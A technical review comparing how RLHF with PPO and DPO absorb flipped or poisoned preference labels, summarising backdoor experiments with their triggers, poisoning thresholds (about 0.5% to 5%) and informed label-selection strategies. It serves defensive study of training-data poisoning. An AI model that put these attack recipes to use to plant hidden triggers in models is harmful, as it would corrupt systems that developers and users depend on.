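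DPO starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward gap is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. At first, the correctly labelled pairs determine the direction of the update because they are the majority. As the model fits them, their weights shrink, while the weights grow on flipped pairs that the model still ranks correctly, against their labels. Later training therefore concentrates increasingly on labels that disagree with the rest, some of which are flipped and some of which are correct but hard to fit.

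For linear rewards and log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues proved in 2024 that the error of the fitted reward model shrinks at least as fast as $(1 - 1/n)^t$ after $t$ steps, and DPO's at least as fast as $(1-\beta/n)^t$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO bound takes about ten times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. These are worst-case guarantees for simplified models, and practitioners choose different learning rates for each method, so they don't establish that real DPO runs stop further from their optimum than reward model training does.

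In RLHF, a team can stop training early at two points, halting the reward model before it fits the flipped labels and PPO before the policy fully exploits the reward. This could make RLHF easier to protect, though a backdoor that the policy learns early would survive both stops. The convergence rates are proved, but the idea that stopping early protects the policy is only a conjecture here, based on the gradient formula and a two-response example.

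### How each method restrains the policy

In theory, both methods optimise an objective with the same KL penalty. RLHF computes this penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so it grows when the policy starts producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model. DPO has no separate KL term in its loss and relies on the reference model's probabilities for the two responses in each pair.

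The difference is largest when a pair has only one label, as most pairs do in a typical dataset. The example had 100 labels for the same pair, which kept the fitted log-odds finite. With a single label favouring A, A wins 100% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting gap is plus infinity, and a flip moves it to minus infinity. Dividing an infinite gap by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the DPO policy overfits whatever the strength of the KL penalty, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains.

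A reward model fitted perfectly to one label would have the same problem. In practice, reward models usually underfit, and *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats an argument from Azar and colleagues that this underfitting keeps RLHF policies moderate. DPO skips the reward model and may lose that protection. If the argument is right, DPO should be more sensitive to isolated flips, but no experiment with flipped labels accompanies the argument.

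Changing the DPO loss can restore a limit on how certain the model becomes of a wrong label. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant by Azar and colleagues, uses a squared error that is smallest when the log-ratio gap is $1/(2\beta)$. With a uniform reference, one label and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds of A become 5, and flipping the label changes them to −5. The flip still cuts the chance of A from 99.3% to 0.7%, so the model learns to prefer the wrong response.

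*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO that enforces the labels more strictly, and warns that this may amplify biases in the data. The strictness is adjustable, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO. The paper suggests choosing the setting based on how much one trusts the labels.

Another option is to give DPO the KL penalty that RLHF has. Song and colleagues added this penalty, measured on the policy's own samples, to the DPO loss. The resulting models beat ordinary DPO on summarisation and stayed closer to the reference model. According to Swamy and colleagues, this does not close the whole gap to training on fresh samples. They compared training with and without fresh samples, using the same regulariser for both, and still found a difference.

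An explicit penalty should protect best against flips that push the policy toward responses the reference policy rarely gives, because those raise the KL divergence most. It offers little protection when the reference policy already gives the harmful answer fairly often. In the A/B example, moving from even odds to always writing B adds at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.07, and with a reward model trained on labels that favour B by 60 to 40, the same move raises the expected reward by far more than that.

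## Measuring how much corruption passes from the reward model into the policy

In RLHF, wrong labels have to change the reward model before they can change the policy. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs was enough to break the reward model, but the policy changed only when they corrupted about 5%. Several teams have since poisoned reward models and trained policies on them, and this gap appears in some of their experiments but not in others.

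### The founding experiment

Rando and Tramèr used Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, about 42,500 preference pairs. They added a secret trigger to the end of the prompt in a random share of the pairs and flipped the label, so that the more harmful response counted as preferred. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones, then trained reward models on the pairs, and then ran PPO for one epoch on the same prompts, triggers included.

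The reward models were tested on about 2,200 held-out pairs with the trigger added. The test measured how often a model gave the higher score to the response that honest annotators preferred. A lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, random pairs | 7B, most harmful pairs | 7B, one topic | 13B, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
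| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

At 0.5% poisoning, or just 212 pairs, the 7B reward model already preferred the more harmful response more often than not when the prompt contained the trigger. If the trigger reversed every preference, the model's accuracy would be 26.7%, because it would be right only where it had been wrong before. At 10% poisoning, its accuracy was within a percentage point of that. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger barely changed at any poisoning rate, which makes the attack hard to notice.

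Rando and Tramèr tested the policies on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, taking each model's most likely answer. A clean 7B reward model then scored the answers for harmfulness, with the trigger removed so that it could not affect the score. Below 5% poisoning, the trigger made little difference. For both sizes of policy, the triggered answers became clearly more harmful at 5% and more harmful still at 10%. Pathmanathan and colleagues later put the threshold for DPO at about 0.5%.

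PPO blocked weak corruption but made strong corruption generalise. When Rando and Tramèr only fine-tuned a 7B model on the poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics, whereas after PPO it did.

### What lowered the threshold

Two changes made the attack succeed with 3% poisoning. One was a second epoch of PPO, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from 5% poisoning and a single epoch. The other was using only poisoned pairs about murder. The attack then worked on prompts about murder but had limited effect on other harmful topics. An attacker who cares about one subject therefore needs less poisoned data than one who targets harmful topics in general.

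Using a 13B model instead of a 7B model made no clear difference, and neither did training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Six other trigger strings had similar effects on the reward model.

Choosing the most harmful pairs gave mixed results. At 0.5%, this attack was weaker than random choice (49.1% accuracy compared with 42.5%), but at 3% it was stronger (29.0% compared with 38.2%). With 2,200 test pairs, these gaps are too large to be sampling error in the test, but they could come from differences between training runs, since there is only one figure for each setting. Alternatively, a couple of hundred extreme examples may teach the reward model to reverse its preferences only in extreme cases. By 5%, the two methods were equally effective, so selection matters most at rates where the policy didn't change.

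### Reward margins

The reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of what happens to the policy. When poisoning rose from 4% to 5%, the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, yet the backdoor appeared in the policy at 5% and not at 4%. Accuracy measures only which response scored higher, but the policy is also affected by the margin, which is how much higher that response scored.

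To see how much this can matter, suppose that before PPO the policy complies with a harmful triggered request once in 1,000 times and otherwise refuses. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward margin in favour of complying. At $\beta = 0.1$:

| Margin for the harmful answer | Chance of complying under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
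| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 96% |

An accuracy test counts all three margins as the same mistake. Rando and Tramèr looked only at each model's most likely answer, and compliance becomes the more likely answer only when the margin passes 0.69. A steady rise in the margin could therefore look like a sudden threshold in their results. Their policies at 3% or 4% may have been complying more often than before, which repeated sampling would have revealed.

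Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's margins on triggered pairs grew with the poisoning rate. But they never varied the margin alone, because a higher poisoning rate also put more triggered prompts into the PPO stage. Their two-epoch run comes closest to separating the two effects. Two epochs at 3% poisoning exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 for one epoch at 5%. The two-epoch run still produced a weaker backdoor, so the strength of the reward model's preference probably mattered too.

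Random flips also shrink margins. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. This roughly matches the Bradley–Terry model, in which randomly flipping 30% of the labels would cut a margin of 2.9 to 0.75 without changing which response scores higher.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared policies trained using PPO on two reward models, one trained on clean labels and the other on labels with 30% flipped at random. The policy from the noisy reward model drifted further from the reference policy and won 48.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for the policy from the clean one. Weaker reward margins alone should have kept it closer to the reference. A likely reason for the drift is that the noisy reward model overrated some responses by accident and PPO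 trained the policy to produce them. So a reward model that still ranks most pairs correctly can produce a much worse policy, even without an attacker.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement between annotators. They did not test this, and it doesn't fit the results well, because tolerance of wrong labels should also protect the reward model, which failed at 0.5% poisoning.

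### Behaviour the policy rarely produces

If the policy always refuses harmful requests during PPO, the reward model's high score for harmful answers never affects its training. Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning more prompts helps the attack because it gives the policy more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. If the policy had a one-in-1,000 chance of complying and gave one answer per prompt, the 212 triggered prompts at 0.5% poisoning would give a 19% chance of at least one compliant answer in an epoch, and the 2,130 at 5% would give an 88% chance.

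If this explanation is right, little corruption should be lost when the policy already produces the rewarded behaviour often. *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much simpler experiment, is consistent with this. It poisoned 10% of a dataset of film reviews so that a trigger word would change whether a model called a review positive or negative. The policy had only two possible answers, so it needed almost no search to find the rewarded one. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time on the reward model and 98.4% on the GPT-2 policy trained with it.

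Answer length is also easy for a policy to explore, because its answers routinely vary in length. Wang and colleagues targeted length by flipping preference labels alone, and fine-tuned their starting model on clean data. After they flipped 5% of the labels, the reward model scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. This nearly removed its bias towards shorter responses without creating a real bias towards longer ones. Yet the policy's average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, an increase of 36%.

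They also tested a rarer behaviour, the use of exclamation marks. Flipping 5% of the labels in favour of responses with more exclamation marks raised their frequency in the policy's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent a policy from picking up a behaviour from corrupted labels. An exclamation mark takes one token and can go into almost any answer, whereas complying with a harmful request means abandoning the refusal from the first few words.

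In Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment, corruption spread during PPO to prompts without the trigger. On those prompts, the reward model's preference for length hardly changed. It scored the longer response higher in 44.3% of pairs, against 43.6% for the clean model. Yet the policy's answers to them grew by 14%, compared with 24% on prompts with the trigger, so checking only the reward model would have missed most of the spread. The same policy answers both kinds of prompt, and behaviour it learns on one carries over to the other.

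### Best-of-n training

Best-of-n training is a simpler alternative to PPO. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on the chosen answers. *Best-of-Venom* tested this method against an attacker who wants the model to mention a chosen brand, group or organisation favourably or unfavourably. The attacker added pairs amounting to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another, and the fine-tuning data also contained the attacker's responses. Training then ran for three rounds, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model choosing among 32 answers per prompt from an 11-billion-parameter policy.

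Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded, meaning that the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers. For ten of the twelve favourable targets, the figure reached at least 95%. Unfavourable mentions were much harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below. Training amplified the corruption here because the winning answers in each round made the wanted behaviour more common in the next.

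The experiment also gives rough thresholds for both explanations. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned policy already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. At that frequency, 32 independent samples have about an 82% chance of including at least one such mention, so the reward model usually has one to select. To succeed, an attack also generally needed a reward model that scored the attacker's response above the originally preferred one at least 82.8% of the time, though one attack succeeded at 71.4%. Both thresholds come from a retrospective look at the same 24 attacks, and nobody has varied the two conditions separately, so they are better read as a description of this set-up than as safety limits.

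One further check does isolate the reward model's effect, by using a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned policy's answers. The clean model rarely chose answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained them. The poisoned policy produced the mentions, but a poisoned reward model was needed to select them while they were still uncommon.

### Starting from a policy that already has the backdoor

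In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest retest of Rando and Tramèr's experiment. They used the same Anthropic comparisons and the same kind of attack, a trigger plus a flipped label, on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The important difference is that they poisoned the fine-tuning data and the preference data separately.

With clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had no meaningful effect on the policy. When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, corrupting 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) made it comply with more than 90% of triggered requests, but PPO with a clean reward model then reduced this to nearly zero.

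Combining the fine-tuning attack with the preference attack worked on the larger models. For Llama-3 8B with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 23) was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful. But when the two attacks used different triggers, at poisoning rates of 1% and 3%, the reward model's trigger had almost no effect on the policy.

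This is the best evidence so far that the starting policy matters. Poisoned fine-tuning gives PPO harmful answers to sample, and the poisoned reward model keeps PPO from training them away. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the fine-tuned model is also the reference policy. Once the reference policy complies with triggered requests, the KL penalty no longer discourages compliance. A low starting probability of compliance protects the policy through both limited sampling and the KL penalty, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

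The strength of the penalty may also explain part of the result. Sanderson and colleagues ran PPO with $\beta = 0.3$. At that setting, the margin needed to make compliance the more likely answer in the one-in-1,000 example is 2.1, three times the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. A team that lowers $\beta$ to get more out of PPO should expect less protection against corruption in the reward model.

The results also seem at odds with Rando and Tramèr's statement, given without figures, that their attack works with clean fine-tuning data. The newer models had dedicated refusal training, which probably made compliant answers rarer at the start, and the PPO settings may also have differed. Until someone repeats the original set-up with clean fine-tuning data, it is safer to treat 5% as the threshold for an attacker who can corrupt both the preference data and the fine-tuning data. In many pipelines, an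 attacker who can corrupt the first can also corrupt the second, because the preferred responses are also used as fine-tuning examples.

### Labels on the policy's own answers

Rando and Tramèr give another reason why poisoning RLHF should be hard. The attacker can't reward the harmful answers that the policy writes, so the attack depends on the reward model generalising to them.

They could not test this, because Anthropic's earlier models had written all the responses in the dataset. Annotators have more influence when a company collects comparisons from the model it is training. An attacker could choose prompts on which that model sometimes complies, and reward it each time it does. Hillel and colleagues studied a user who similarly prompts a model until it produces a false claim, then upvotes the claim. The attack changed what the model told other users. This shows that access to the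 model's own answers is useful to an attacker, but measuring how much of the gap it explains would require a matching attack using answers the model did not write.

### Where the 5% figure applies

The figure depends on the PPO stage reusing the poisoned prompts. Sanderson and colleagues also reused them, so neither experiment covers a pipeline that takes its PPO prompts from another source. Attacks that target length or a topic could still work in such a pipeline, because ordinary prompts are enough to activate them.

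Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested a topical attack of this kind, in which a hypothetical dishonest training platform flips the labels on pairs involving hate speech. Flipping all of those pairs lowered the overall accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and of another from 66.7% to 63.4%. They report that PPO then steered the language model towards the unwanted behaviour. They measure the proportion of labels flipped as a percentage of the hate-speech pairs, not of the whole dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the 5%.

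Harmfulness scores are also incomplete. Rando and Tramèr scored answers with a reward model that agreed with human annotators on about 73% of pairs, which is accurate enough for comparing averages but not for judging individual answers. The poisoned policies stayed harmless by its scores on prompts without the trigger. But in the paper's sample conversations, the policies with 10% poisoning answered several of those prompts with only an ellipsis, a harmless change that a user would notice.

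The evidence on model size is thin. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters resisted the combined attack even when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, while the larger models did not. But small models are not always resistant, since GPT-2, at a similar size, was completely compromised on the film-review task. The largest policy in any of these attack experiments has 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether more or less of the corruption would reach much larger models.

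Many teams have also moved from PPO to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO can use a learned reward model to score the answers, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, and corrupted labels can then affect the policy through that model, as they do under PPO. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out because they consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning, but the form they describe uses no preference labels, because a fixed rule scores the answers, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Rule-based scoring is also vulnerable to data poisoning, as *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data planted a jailbreak backdoor with no reward model involved.

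No published study seems to have tested GRPO with a reward model trained on poisoned preferences. The explanations above suggest that it could be more exposed than PPO. Standard GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, so a small but consistent difference in reward can change the policy about as much as a large one. Sampling several answers per prompt also makes a rare answer more likely to appear. However, if every answer in the group is a refusal, there is no harmful answer to reward. A team that uses GRPO with a learned reward model has no measured threshold to rely on and would need to run its own poisoning test, sampling many answers per prompt.

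## Measuring how much corruption DPO absorbs, and comparing the two fairly

Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the preference pairs before their backdoor reached a policy trained with PPO. The best-known figure for DPO is 0.5%, from Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose work Sanderson and colleagues cite as establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. But the two figures come from very different attacks. In the DPO attack, the attacker knew much more about the model, and the model was trained for more epochs.

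### Choosing which labels to flip

Pathmanathan and colleagues published their experiments in June 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. They used the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr and created the same kind of backdoor by adding a trigger to the prompt and flipping the label. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, with $\beta = 0.1$. To save computation, they used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

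Their random attacker flipped the labels of pairs chosen at random. Their informed attacker first trained the same model with DPO on clean labels, then flipped the pairs that this model ranked most confidently, where a wrong label has nearly its maximum effect on training. They also tried choosing pairs by their gradients and spreading the choice across topics, but neither worked better than using confidence alone.

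GPT-4 rated the answers to 200 triggered test prompts from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The average ratings for Llama 2 were:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random, 2 epochs | Informed, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Informed, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
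| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The famous result is the 3.42 in the last column. After five epochs of training, the attacker did as much harm with 212 well-chosen pairs as with a random 4% of the pairs. After two epochs, the same 212 pairs had almost no effect on the rating.

The ratings are noisy. After five epochs, random poisoning scored lower at 5% than at 4%, but a reward model trained on clean labels ranked the two in the opposite order. Differences of half a point mean little, but the gap of 1.16 between informed and random choice at 0.5% poisoning is probably real.

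The clean reward model also scored the other two models. The next table gives the difference in harmfulness it measured between answers with and without the trigger after five epochs. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% informed | 1% random | 1% informed | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
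| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

On this measure, 0.5% informed poisoning had less effect than 4% random poisoning in every model, and only about half the effect in Mistral and Gemma. At 1%, informed poisoning roughly matched the effect of 4% random poisoning in Llama 2 and Gemma and clearly exceeded it in Mistral. Across the three models, informed poisoning therefore needed about a quarter as many flips as random poisoning, rather than an eighth or a tenth.

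To get this advantage, the attacker needs the preference data, the model and enough computing power for a clean training run. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would choose many pairs that differ from those chosen with the right one, although the choices for Mistral and Gemma overlap by 22%, or about 47 pairs out of 212, where chance would give one. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured only this overlap and did not train one model on pairs chosen with another, so it is unknown how much damage a wrong guess would do. The overlap alone can't show this, because pairs can be influential for a model without being at the top of its list.

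### More epochs and a lower beta

Extra epochs helped the attacker most near the threshold. For Llama 2, training for five epochs instead of two raised the rating from 2.09 to 3.42 with 0.5% informed poisoning, but only from 4.18 to 4.24 with 4%, where the backdoor was already strong. Stopping after one or two epochs may protect against a small number of flips, but it offers little protection against a larger attack.

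Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ also strengthened the backdoor in Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the pairs poisoned. One would expect this from the formula for the optimal policy, in which a lower $\beta$ magnifies whatever preference the labels contain. The attacker flips every label on triggered prompts, so the labels there all favour the harmful response.

The same formula predicts a different effect for attacks without a trigger. If most labels on a topic are still correct, a low $\beta$ magnifies the correct preference, and it does harm only once most of the labels are flipped. No published experiment appears to have varied $\beta$ under such an attack, so the backdoor result isn't a good reason to choose a high $\beta$ when labellers can't edit the prompts to add a trigger.

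### Attacks without a trigger

DPO was much harder to poison without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip about 25% of the labels, or 10,600 pairs, even when they chose the pairs well. This had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. On Mistral, even a backdoor attack on randomly chosen pairs was more effective than well-chosen flips without a trigger.

Comparing the attack with 50% random flips helps explain its effect. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which response is better, so a model trained on them should mostly fail to learn from the safety data rather than learn to prefer harm. The experiment can't distinguish these outcomes, because it measured harm relative to a model trained on clean safety labels.

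In a team of 40 labellers with equal workloads, ten would have to flip all their labels to corrupt 25% of the dataset, and they would also need to be given the right pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues call such an attack impractical, but their attacker was trying to make the model harmful on every topic. Someone who only wants to change the answers on one topic needs a majority of the labels on that topic, which could be a small part of the dataset.

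### Why 0.5% and 5% are hard to compare

Papers often cite the 0.5% figure without its conditions. For example, *SAFER* (2025), a paper on finding safety-related features inside reward models, says that poisoning 0.5% of the data can embed a backdoor through DPO, but does not mention how the attacker chose the pairs. The table compares the conditions of the two experiments.

| | DPO at 0.5% | RLHF at 5% |
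|---|---|---|
| Study | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Rando and Tramèr |
| Choice of pairs | those a clean model ranked most confidently | random |
| Attacker's knowledge | the model, the data and a clean training run | none of these |
| Training | five epochs of DPO | one epoch of PPO on a poisoned reward model |
| Fine-tuning | LoRA, training small added matrices | Safe-RLHF code, with an added loss to preserve general language skills |
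| Test | GPT-4 ratings and clean reward scores on 200 prompts | clean reward scores on 224 prompts |

Neither team set in advance the level of harm that would count as success. Both looked at the scores and judged where the backdoor had appeared, so a gap of a percentage point or two between their thresholds could reflect a difference in judgement.

The gap between RLHF and DPO shrinks when the conditions are more alike. A second epoch of PPO lowered the RLHF threshold to 3%, while after two epochs of DPO, the 0.5% attack on Llama 2 hardly changed the GPT-4 rating. When the corrupted examples were chosen at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues put the DPO threshold at 4% to 5% and concluded that the two methods were about equally robust.

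That conclusion is imprecise because they tested random DPO poisoning only at 1% and 4%. Poisoning 1% of the data had little effect on Llama 2 and Mistral, while 4% had a large effect. The threshold could be 2% or 3%, which would make DPO somewhat more vulnerable than RLHF even to a random attacker.

The tenfold gap depends on an informed choice of which pairs to poison, and nobody has developed an equally good informed attack on PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar idea, poisoning the pairs with the largest score gaps under a clean reward model, much as the informed DPO attacker did with implicit rewards. They got mixed results on the reward model. They also ran PPO with these pairs at a 3% poisoning rate, but at that rate they report success only for a second epoch and for an attack on a single topic.

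Choosing which labels to flip can still help an attacker against RLHF. Wang and colleagues got much longer answers from PPO with chosen flips than with random ones, and Entezami and Naseh chose flips by topic. But these attackers picked pairs by content, without trying to predict which flips would still affect the policy after both reward modelling and PPO. A good attack would have to find pairs that change the reward model in ways the policy can discover during PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages make this difficult, and leave the search for such pairs to later work.

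### Two experiments that trained both methods

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared PPO and DPO in an appendix. They poisoned 10% of the pairs at random, set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both, and gave DPO two epochs to match one epoch of reward model training plus one of PPO. The two policies became harmful to a similar degree. This is the most closely matched comparison in the literature, but 10% is about twice the threshold for either method, so the experiment shows that both fail under heavy poisoning without showing which fails at a lower poisoning rate.

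Sanderson and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates and got a very different result. They used the same dataset, with one trigger and random flips for both methods, and counted how many harmful requests the model complied with. With DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, 92.8% of triggered attacks succeeded when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned, and all of them succeeded at 2%. PPO resisted 5% poisoning when only the preference data was poisoned.

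If the two set-ups had been equivalent, this would be strong evidence that DPO is several times more exposed to random backdoor flips. They were not. The DPO runs updated all the model's weights, while the PPO runs used LoRA. The value of $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, which could matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a policy that complies once in 1,000 times, a reward gap of 1 in favour of complying has these effects:

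| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of complying grow | Chance of complying under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 2.7% |

The same corrupted preference makes the backdoor behaviour nearly certain at one setting of $\beta$ and barely visible at the other. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the true effect of $\beta$ was probably smaller, but we cannot tell from these runs how much of the difference came from the method.

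The DPO result also helps fill the gap that Pathmanathan and colleagues left between 1% and 4%, since it suggests that random backdoor flips can succeed against DPO at around 2%, at least with full fine-tuning on a newer model. On current evidence, it is safer to assume that DPO is the more vulnerable of the two to backdoors, though the size of the difference is unknown.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data as well lowered the threshold further. Clean DPO removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, even when Sanderson and colleagues had poisoned 4% of the refusal examples. But poisoning 0.5% of those examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%. They describe this as the same total budget as 1.5% of the preference pairs, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The combined attack was more effective than the attack on DPO alone and used fewer poisoned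 examples, about 450 (23 fine-tuning examples and 425 preference pairs) compared with about 640.

A later PPO stage may not clean up a poisoned DPO model. When Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO and then PPO on Llama-3 8B, a backdoor from the DPO stage persisted if the PPO reward model was also poisoned. When the backdoor was planted during earlier fine-tuning, clean DPO largely removed it before PPO could strengthen it. Teams that run DPO and then PPO should protect the DPO data at least as carefully as their other training data.

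### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey, covering 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The main experiments used DPO with one epoch of LoRA training, and the researchers kept the earlier fine-tuning data clean. They tested two attacks, both of which depended on a trigger. One rewrote the preferred response in 3% of the pairs to mention a chosen brand, politician or political issue. The other flipped the labels on 5% of the pairs to make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

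For planted mentions, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of how often the model made the mention. With $r$ for the poisoned share and $f$ for the frequency, the fit for one brand and Llama-3 8B was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by $e^{1.43}$, or about 4.2. With the same brand, the factor was 2.6 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 4.7 for Qwen-1.5 14B.

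Fu and colleagues' equation predicts that very small amounts of poisoned data change a model little, although they take their result as a sign that even a minimal amount can change it substantially. The equation predicts that Llama-3 mentions the brand in 0.06% of answers without poisoning, 0.12% at 0.5% poisoning and 4.5% at 3%. Growth like this looks like a threshold to anyone who tests only a few rates, because the behaviour is too rare to notice at the lowest ones.

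The line also can't continue indefinitely, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. For Llama-3 and the most easily planted name, the fitted line passes 100% at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%, so it reasonably describes only the early growth.

Results varied widely even at a fixed poisoning rate. Averaged over the four planted subjects, attack success ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5 14B. One subject appeared in 47% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers and another in under 1%. Changing only the trigger phrase raised the success rate for one brand on Llama-3 8B from 5.6% to 96.6%. Given this variation, a difference between 0.5% and 5% in two separate studies is weak evidence about the training methods unless the studies also share a model, a trigger and a target behaviour.

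Longer training did not always help the attacker. Yi-1.5 9B was almost immune after one epoch. With more epochs the increase in planted mentions fluctuated, and it was still below ten percentage points after five. The strong effect of epochs in Llama 2 may not hold for every model.

### Larger models

Larger models were not consistently safer. The Qwen-2.5 family has the widest range of sizes in the benchmark. The table gives the percentage-point increase in planted mentions and, for flipped labels, the average fall in quality scores after the trigger.

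| Qwen-2.5 model | Planted mentions | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.5B | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| 3B | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |

In this family, the larger models were generally easier to corrupt. In Llama 2, the planted mentions had a larger effect on the smaller model, at 66.9 points for the 7B model and 12.0 for the 13B model. They had little effect on either Yi-1.5 model.

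Part of the steady rise in the last column comes from how Fu and colleagues measured damage. They subtracted the poisoned model's score from the clean model's, so a model with a higher clean score can lose more points. On helpfulness, the 0.5B model lost 36 points from a clean score of 46, and the 14B model lost 53 from 65. As shares of the clean score, these losses are similar, at 78% and 82%. On honesty, however, the loss grew from under 1% of the clean score to 16%, so the larger model was more vulnerable on that measure.

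The benchmark stops at 32 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models. A team shouldn't assume that a larger model will tolerate corrupted labels, or that testing them on a small model will predict how they will affect a large one.

### Changing the loss

Fu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on poisoned data with DPO and four related losses, none of which involves training a separate reward model. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and rDPO corrects for an assumed rate of random flips. SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, while SLiC-HF combines a margin between the two responses with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred one.

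| Loss | Fall in helpfulness after the trigger | Fall in harmlessness after the trigger | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |

IPO resisted the backdoor best, with an average fall of 22.7 points compared with 30.0 for DPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to IPO's protection against overfitting. But poisoning also changed IPO's helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts the most, by 21.4 points. The benchmark does not record whether those scores rose or fell. If they fell, IPO's resistance to the backdoor came with a considerable loss of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

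They describe rDPO as more vulnerable to the attack, but its average fall was 28.6 points, slightly less than DPO's. It did worse than DPO only on helpfulness, by half a point. Differences this small between single training runs are not enough to rank the losses. Only IPO's result stands out, and it is a modest improvement that leaves most of the backdoor in place.

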